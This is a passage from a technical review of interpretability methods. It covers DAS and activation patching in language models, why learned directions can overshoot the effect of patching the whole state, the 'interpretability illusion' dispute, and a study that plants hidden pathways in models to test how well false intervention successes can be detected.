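The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts d, usually to make the source's answer as probable as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. DAS copies one learned mixture of all the numbers in the vector (896 in this model) rather than a single number. DAS has no strength setting, and the part it copies is never longer than Δ.

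At the readout, the learned direction moved the answer by 2.98 T, averaged over 100 test pairs and three training runs. Copying the entire vector, which includes the component along that direction, moves the answer by exactly T.

This happens on more than one task. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject, and concluded that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features". Tanyel and Ayvaz used scores from the paper's appendix to calculate that the median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as the score for whole-state patching at each of nine model sizes.

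### How a part can exceed the whole

For a small change to the state, the effect on z is approximately the dot product of that change with w, the gradient of z. If we split Δ into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction, as when a part worth +3 and a remainder worth −2 make a whole worth +1. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved this to first order, which means ignoring the curvature of the network's response, and checked the proof in Lean.

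We might take the −2 for a second feature that works against the concept. The learned direction would then be a purer version of the concept, and its larger effect would be good news. But a two-dimensional example from the paper shows that no second feature is necessary. Suppose the concept changes the state by Δ = (1, 0) and the answer depends equally on both numbers, so w = (1, 1). The direction halfway between Δ and w is about (0.924, 0.383), and copying along it gives these results:

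| What the experimenter copies | Change to the state | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along the halfway direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The concept never changes the second number, but copying along a slanted direction raises it by 0.354, and the rest of the change lowers it by the same amount. The excess comes from how we split Δ, not from two opposing processes in the network. If w were (0, 1), as in the geometry of a dormant pathway, copying the whole state would have no effect, but copying along the halfway direction would still have an effect of 0.5.

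When all input pairs share the same two answers, the largest effect that one direction can have at the readout is approximately

½·(1 + 1/cos θ) × T

where θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction that the answer depends on. At 45° this gives 1.207 T, as in the example. In the models that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives about 3.3 T. An excess of this size is therefore available before any training, and the angle predicted the measured maximum to within a few per cent for the typical task.

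A second feature could still explain some cases, because the two sentences in CausalGym's agreement tasks can differ in the noun as well as in its number, for example "senators" and "minister". If changing the noun shifted the answer back toward the original, whole-state patching would understate the effect of number. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs that differ only in number. The learned directions still had median effects of 1.20 to 2.14 T, depending on the model, which is about the same as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that these pairs can't separate number from other features of the plural form.

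### Changing only what training rewards

Within the limit set by geometry, the training objective determines how large an excess a method finds. DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the source answer's probability. This loss keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, so training favours a larger effect even after the patched model matches the source run.

To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced cross-entropy with the squared difference between each pair's patched effect and its total effect, which penalises overshooting as well as undershooting. They kept the training pairs and the initial directions the same. The experiment covered 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and gave 1,168 usable combinations.

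With cross-entropy, the learned direction exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations where it had been found that a single direction could do so. The median effect over all combinations was 2.34 T. With squared error, the median distance from T was 3%, so nearly all of the typical excess at the readout disappeared.

Training towards T predictably ends near T, and many different directions can have that effect, so the experiment does not show that the squared-error direction is the network's own representation of the concept. The result shows that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on what the experimenter chose to reward, so the larger effect is not better evidence.

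The excess persists on new inputs because a direction can overshoot on every input. On held-out prompts about cities, people and objects, cross-entropy still exceeded T in 223 of the 224 combinations where it could.

Inside the network, T is no longer the right target. In 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models, directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching. Directions trained with a squared error to match T also overshot, by a median of 0.09 T, because most places pass on only part of the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained them to match each place's own G instead, their effects were close to G. The difference between the average states of the two classes, which needs no training on the output, also had an effect close to G in most tasks.

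The CausalGym results fit this account once we correct an error. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's released code swaps the token positions of the two inputs, which matters in 19 of the 29 tasks. They reran these tasks with the correct positions on five small models. The difference of averages then scored 96–98% of the ceiling set by whole-state patching, and linear probes scored 96–100%. DAS, the only one of these methods that rewards a larger effect, scored 1.9 to 3.7 times the ceiling.

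Arora and colleagues suspected in CausalGym that DAS benefited from training on the model's outputs. As a control, they replaced the correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" and subtracted the score on this meaningless task. In the largest model they tested, the score of DAS fell from 9.95 to 2.48, below the 3.79 of a linear probe. This control measures how easily a method can produce any answer we ask for, whereas the ceiling measures how much of the effect the network itself produces at a particular place.

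### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting a learned effect e together with the effect of the whole state:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same place, with a confidence interval. Because a place may matter only in combination with another, also measure how much it adds when the experimenter patches one other region of the same layer, and use the larger result, G*. At the readout, G* is simply T.
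2. Report e/G*. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If G* is not clearly above zero but e is, do not take e as evidence that the network uses this place.

They also recommend repeating the patch with every later attention weight fixed at its value in the base run. This shows whether the learned direction works by changing how strongly later tokens draw on the patched one. The film review gives examples of each outcome:

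| Place | Learned effect e | Whole state G* | e/G* | Share of e lost with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 T | 0.50 T | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 T | 0.54 T | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 T | 0.10 T | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 T | 1 T | 2.98 | 0% |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 T | about 0 | – | 88% |

At "cherished" in layer 10, the network passes on only a tenth of the total effect, and most of what the learned direction adds depends on changed attention. Without the third column, this would look like the most important place before the readout.

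The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training. It measures only the size of an effect, so a ratio of 1 does not show that a direction represents the concept. A ratio below 1 is not evidence against a direction either, because the whole state may have its full effect only together with another region.

A ratio above 1 also needs a confidence interval. Tigges and colleagues reported that one learned sentiment direction achieved 109.8% of the total effect in Pythia-1.4b. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the experiment and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. That interval includes 100%, so we can't be confident that this direction exceeds the ceiling.

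They state several other limits. All the models were base versions without instruction training, and most of the measurements inside the network come from models with at most a billion parameters. G* misses effects that need three or more regions together, or that run through the earlier tokens of a region. The first-order theory works well at the readout, except in Gemma-2-9B, which caps its output scores. It is less reliable inside the network, where some learned effects exceeded the predicted maximum. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, since it uses measured effects.

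### Applying the ceiling to a single neuron

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied directions that copy part of one run into another, and say their numbers do not apply to steering, editing or ablation. They did not test the ceiling on entity cells, so using it there is an inference from their results.

The ceiling control is worth trying here because keeping the best of nine injection scales, as Yona and colleagues did, is also a search that favours large effects. DAS never copies more than the difference between two real states, but large injection scales remove that restriction. At α = 1, the injection moves an entity cell only as far from its average as the name itself would. If this produced 2% of the name's total effect and the response stayed proportional, α = 64 would produce 128%, and a neuron with a minor role in ordinary recall would seem to have a larger effect than the name.

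Yona and colleagues already calculate a suitable ratio, RelProb, which is 1 when the neuron does as well as the name. They set a minimum for it but no maximum.

A ratio of probabilities can also hide an excess. If the correct token has a probability of 0.95 when the prompt names the entity, the ratio can never exceed 1.05, however strong the injection. Log odds avoid this limit. Let z now be the log odds of the correct token against all others, and let

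F = (z_injected − z_mean) / (z_named − z_mean)

where z_mean comes from the run with mean initialisation alone and z_named from the concept-present run. If z is −6 with the mean alone and 0 with the name, an injection that reaches −1.5 has F = 0.75, and one that reaches 3 has F = 1.5. Questions on which the name makes little difference should be left out, because dividing by a number near zero makes F meaningless. Pass@5 cannot replace F, because it gives the same credit to an injection that matches the name and one that far exceeds it.

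An F above 1 is a warning but not a refutation. A neuron that represents only one meaning of an ambiguous name, such as "Georgia", might reasonably make the answer more certain. Mixing two runs can also overshoot without any search. In Pythia-410m, copying the whole state at the two words that differ between the reviews produced about 120% of the total effect at two layers. The warning is more serious if F exceeds 1 only at a high α. Tuning α until F equals 1 would make F meaningless, so it would be better to report F at α = 1 or at a scale chosen on a separate question.

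The concept-present run is also a generous ceiling, because the name can influence the answer through every layer, while the injection acts at only one. A stricter comparison would copy the whole residual stream from the last token of "Barack Obama" to X, just after the layer that contains the Obama neuron. If injecting the neuron had a larger effect than this copy, the later layers would be responding to something that the name does not normally supply there.

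## Planted hidden pathways: the right answer by a route the network does not use

An injection can reach the right answer through a *dormant pathway*, a route that ordinary inputs leave inactive, even if it starts from a sensible average and outperforms both wrong-unit substitutions and noise of the same length. An effect larger than the network's own is a warning sign, but it may not appear. A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show how an injection can activate a dormant pathway.

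### Three neurons and a false direction

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a network that takes a number x, computes three activations and returns y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input x, and it comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also carries x, but it is disconnected because its weight in the output is zero. The second neuron is dormant, which means that it is 0 on every input but would change the output if it took any other value.

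Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy activations from a run on 5. Distributed alignment search (DAS) copies along a learned direction, so we also try the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (0.707, 0.707, 0). The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along this direction is (2, 2, 0).

| What we copy from the run on 5 | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
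| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Halfway direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the halfway direction has exactly the same effect as patching the neuron that carries the signal. It takes the difference between the runs in the first neuron, which cannot affect the output, and adds half of it to the second neuron, which can. Copying the full values of both neurons reveals the problem, because the second neuron is 0 in both runs and the output stays at 1.

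### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little to the task.

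They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's 3,072 activations that would make the model behave as though the two names had swapped places. Their main measure was the logit difference, which here is the log odds of the correct name against the repeated one. It averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. They also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

| What they copied at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Share of answers that became the repeated name |
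|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The −8% means that copying the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. But copying along one direction inside the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference, and most of that effect depended on the disconnected part. The MLP's 3,072 activations feed into a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of activity have no effect on the MLP's output.

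In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part of the direction made little difference. Here "disconnected" means that the three main name-copying heads do not read it, though other heads might. Makelov and colleagues consider this direction faithful to the model's computation, but Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that it too has a larger effect than copying the whole state.

Memorisation probably does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The effect therefore cannot be evidence that this MLP learned to represent the order of the names.

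In a similar experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL, intervening along a single MLP direction could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues also showed that edits by ROME, the weight-editing method that Hase and colleagues studied, closely resemble interventions along one direction in layers 20 to 35. This may explain why ROME can work in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

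### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They dispute what the numbers mean, but got much the same numbers when they repeated the experiment with names. Intervening on the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, and intervening on the MLP changed 4%.

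Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They also object to measuring success by the logit difference. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference shrinks by about half, but the answer stays the same. This example is extreme because the model normally starts far from a tie. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually carry a signal together, so three effects of this size would change the answer.

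The criticism of the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model output "Rome", and Wu and colleagues suspect many directions could do that without representing anything about the Eiffel Tower.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that a genuine direction can fail the test of removing its disconnected part. In the three-neuron network, the genuine direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. When they patched from 5 into 1 with only the connected part, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction kept 20% of its effect.

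This figure depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse. The false direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects it. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test separates genuine directions from false ones.

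Natural inputs can vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine direction will often have a disconnected part, and finding one does not prove that the direction is wrong. Wu and colleagues would treat a confirmed dormant pathway as an interesting discovery about the network's latent structure.

Makelov and colleagues concede that if we rotate the coordinates of the three-neuron network, the false direction takes over the role of the genuine one. They also concede that the MLP in GPT-2 might contain two real signals that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, because their argument predicts such a direction in nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components, and they found one even when the weights were random. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the version of their paper that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024.

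The −8% for the whole MLP matters more than the 46.7% for one direction when the claim is about how GPT-2 normally tracks the order of names. The 46.7% is still a real effect, and it is relevant to claims about what an experimenter can make the model do from that MLP.

### How interventions leave the natural range

A dormant pathway becomes active when an intervention creates a state that ordinary inputs do not. Grant, Han and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such states are easy to create. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first activation from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each value occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with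 sides parallel to the axes avoids this for every pair of states.

They also tested three common methods in language models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. All three methods produced states that were further from the natural ones than a comparison sample of natural states was. Because they report distances between whole sets of states, the result shows that the problem affects several methods, but not how often interventions leave the natural range.

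Moving an activation outside its normal range can be harmless. The change may lie in a direction that does not affect later layers, or those layers may depend only on whether a value is positive, so raising it from 2 to 5 makes no difference. An unusual state may also be acceptable in a test of what controls the output but misleading in a test of how the network normally works.

One of their examples shows the harmful case. A small network labels an input A if the sum of three later units is above zero, and B otherwise. The third of these units computes

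max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Of the three units computed from each state, the third is 0 for all four states. To turn B into A, we add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the state (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two at 0. The label therefore changes to A entirely through a unit that is inactive for every natural A state.

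Adding the same vector to the other B state also changes the label, but through a unit that the network uses for real A inputs. The output alone does not distinguish the two cases. Grant and colleagues add that an active hidden unit can have other effects in contexts the experimenter has not tried, so they recommend testing an intervention in varied contexts.

One possible safeguard is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, flags patched activations by their Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. It treats a flagged patch as probably spurious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. But a genuine success also has a large effect, so the check works only if distance distinguishes genuine successes from false ones.

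### Planting pathways to know the truth

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions work by a route the network does not use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 6.9B. They ran about 1.4 million interventions. In one task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

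Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the rescaled input to a later MLP at the last token and u is a direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. If that highest value is 2.0 and b is 2.1, the unit is at 0 on every prompt. An intervention that raises u·x to 3.1 turns the unit on, and the unit then influences the answer.

They planted 24 such units at a time, in four designs. Three are visible in individual neurons, because one adds new neurons and the other two drive either one or 64 existing neurons beyond their usual range. The fourth spreads the signal over 128 existing neurons and caps each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

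Liu and Chen tested whether a success was false by repeating the intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had depended on a pathway that the original model does not have.

They then tested how well various scores detect these false successes without access to the planted pathways. The figures below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

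| Score | Pathways visible in individual neurons | Every neuron within its range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons to their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting onto similar natural runs, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states at the injection site is a poor guide to whether a success is genuine. On the task with pronouns, distance to the nearest natural state scored below 0.5 for every model and design, which means that false successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. In a small synthetic network, distance thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful cases also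 flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones.

### Holding later neurons to their natural range

The clamping test looks at what happens after the injection.

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the intervention while forcing each of these neurons to stay within its range.
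3. Measure how much of the preference for the answer is lost, and divide by the median preference on ordinary prompts.

Suppose the median logit difference on ordinary prompts is 4, and an intervention produces a difference of 3 in favour of "are". If clamping leaves the difference at 3, the score is 0 and the effect did not depend on unusual values. If clamping lowers the difference to 0.5, the score is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. If the difference falls to −2, the answer has changed and the score is 1.25.

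The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 are high partly because the three visible designs are easy for this test. A newly added neuron has a natural range of zero, so clamping switches it off, and Liu and Chen used nearly the same operation to decide which successes were false. They call these designs a sanity check. The scores are also averages over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the GPT-2 interventions for the pronoun task, the scores for the visible designs fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76.

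The test often fails when every neuron stays in range. Suppose that on ordinary prompts, two later neurons each vary between 0 and 1 but are never both above 0.5. If an intervention sets both to 0.9, clamping changes neither. On the three larger models, the scores for this design were only 0.39 to 0.70.

Liu and Chen therefore tried moving each later layer's activations onto the pattern formed by the 30 most similar natural runs before clamping them. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 for the Pythia models, and to 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B on verbs. But on pronouns the scores were 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B, no better than chance. They regard these pathways as an open problem.

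### Training and overshooting both find hidden routes

A method that searches for a successful intervention may select a hidden route over the one the model uses. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible planted pathways, those pathways supplied more than half of the preference in 81–100% of its successes with pronouns. With verbs, the share was only 0.2–7% in GPT-2, because the model's own signal was strong enough, but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A high success rate on new examples does not rule out this problem, because the hidden route works on those too.

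In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers during training cut the share of successes dominated by visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5% on the pronoun task. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal, 92–100% of its remaining successes relied mainly on planted pathways, even with the penalty.

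A direction trained without any hidden pathway present can also activate one when applied at a higher strength. Liu and Chen trained directions on the unmodified models, then applied them at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength to the models with planted pathways. In the three larger models, visible pathways dominated 31–63% of the successes with pronouns. The planted units were designed to respond to overshooting, so these percentages do not estimate the risk in an ordinary model.

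### What unmodified models show

Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the original models, with a third task based on the sentences about Mary and John. They counted a success as suspect if clamping reduced the preference by more than its typical size, which gives a score above 1. For whole-state patching, adding average differences, and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

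Qwen2.5-7B gave different results when the experimenters barred DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the one or four directions in which natural states vary most. On verbs, 49 of 154 successes were suspect with one of these high-variance directions barred, and 47 of 155 with four, or about 30% in each case. All the suspect successes came from interventions at the last token. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes across the three tasks was suspect with one direction barred.

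The 0.8% and the 30% therefore come from different kinds of intervention and do not show that Qwen2.5-7B is generally more prone to the problem. In the suspect cases, the intervention pushed neurons beyond their range, but these neurons are often active on ordinary prompts rather than normally silent. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may react to the clamping itself and exaggerate the loss.

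The low figures do not rule out hidden pathways either. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of false successes when the pathway was visible in individual neurons, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss routes through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the dormant effects of learned directions in unmodified models run mostly through attention and that the size of the change does not reveal them.

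### A neuron at many times its usual value

Yona and colleagues did not train the direction of their entity-cell injections, which makes a hidden route less likely than with DAS. Accidental routes are also unlikely to have supplied the right answers to 69 questions. The injection scale α is a greater concern. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if the values it takes on real inputs barely affect the output but some other value has a large effect. A single neuron can meet this definition.

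In the earlier example, the Obama neuron had an average activation of 0.2 and an activation of 3.2 when the prompt named Obama. Suppose a later unit promotes "Michelle" only when the neuron's activation exceeds 5. At α = 1, the neuron is at 3.2 and the later unit is inactive, just as it is when the prompt names Obama. At α = 2, the neuron reaches 6.2 and the later unit activates, as it would at every higher scale up to 200.

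The injection would pass all three of the usual controls even though the model never uses the later unit to recall Obama's wife. Mean initialisation alone leaves the neuron at 0.2, the Trump neuron does not activate the later unit, and noise of the same length would rarely point in the right direction to activate it.

An answer that appears at α = 1 is better evidence, but mean initialisation still combines one neuron's Obama value with the averages of all the others. Another neuron might normally cancel part of the Obama neuron's output, and setting that other neuron to its average would remove the cancellation. Grant and colleagues give a toy example of two activations that cancel on every natural input, though they think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. To check for cancellation, we could copy all the MLP activations in that layer from the run that names Obama. If copying them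 all restored far fewer answers than copying the single neuron, the result would resemble the contrast between −8% and 46.7% in GPT-2.

No published study appears to have applied Liu and Chen's test to entity cells, although Qwen2.5-7B is the main model in one paper and among the four in the other. The test would need far more than two questions per entity, because it estimates each neuron's range from many ordinary runs with the same answer. It would also have to cover the tokens between X and the end of the prompt, as well as the attention heads that carry information between them. The experimenter could then repeat each injection at all nine values of α and record the highest value at which the answer stays correct under clamping.
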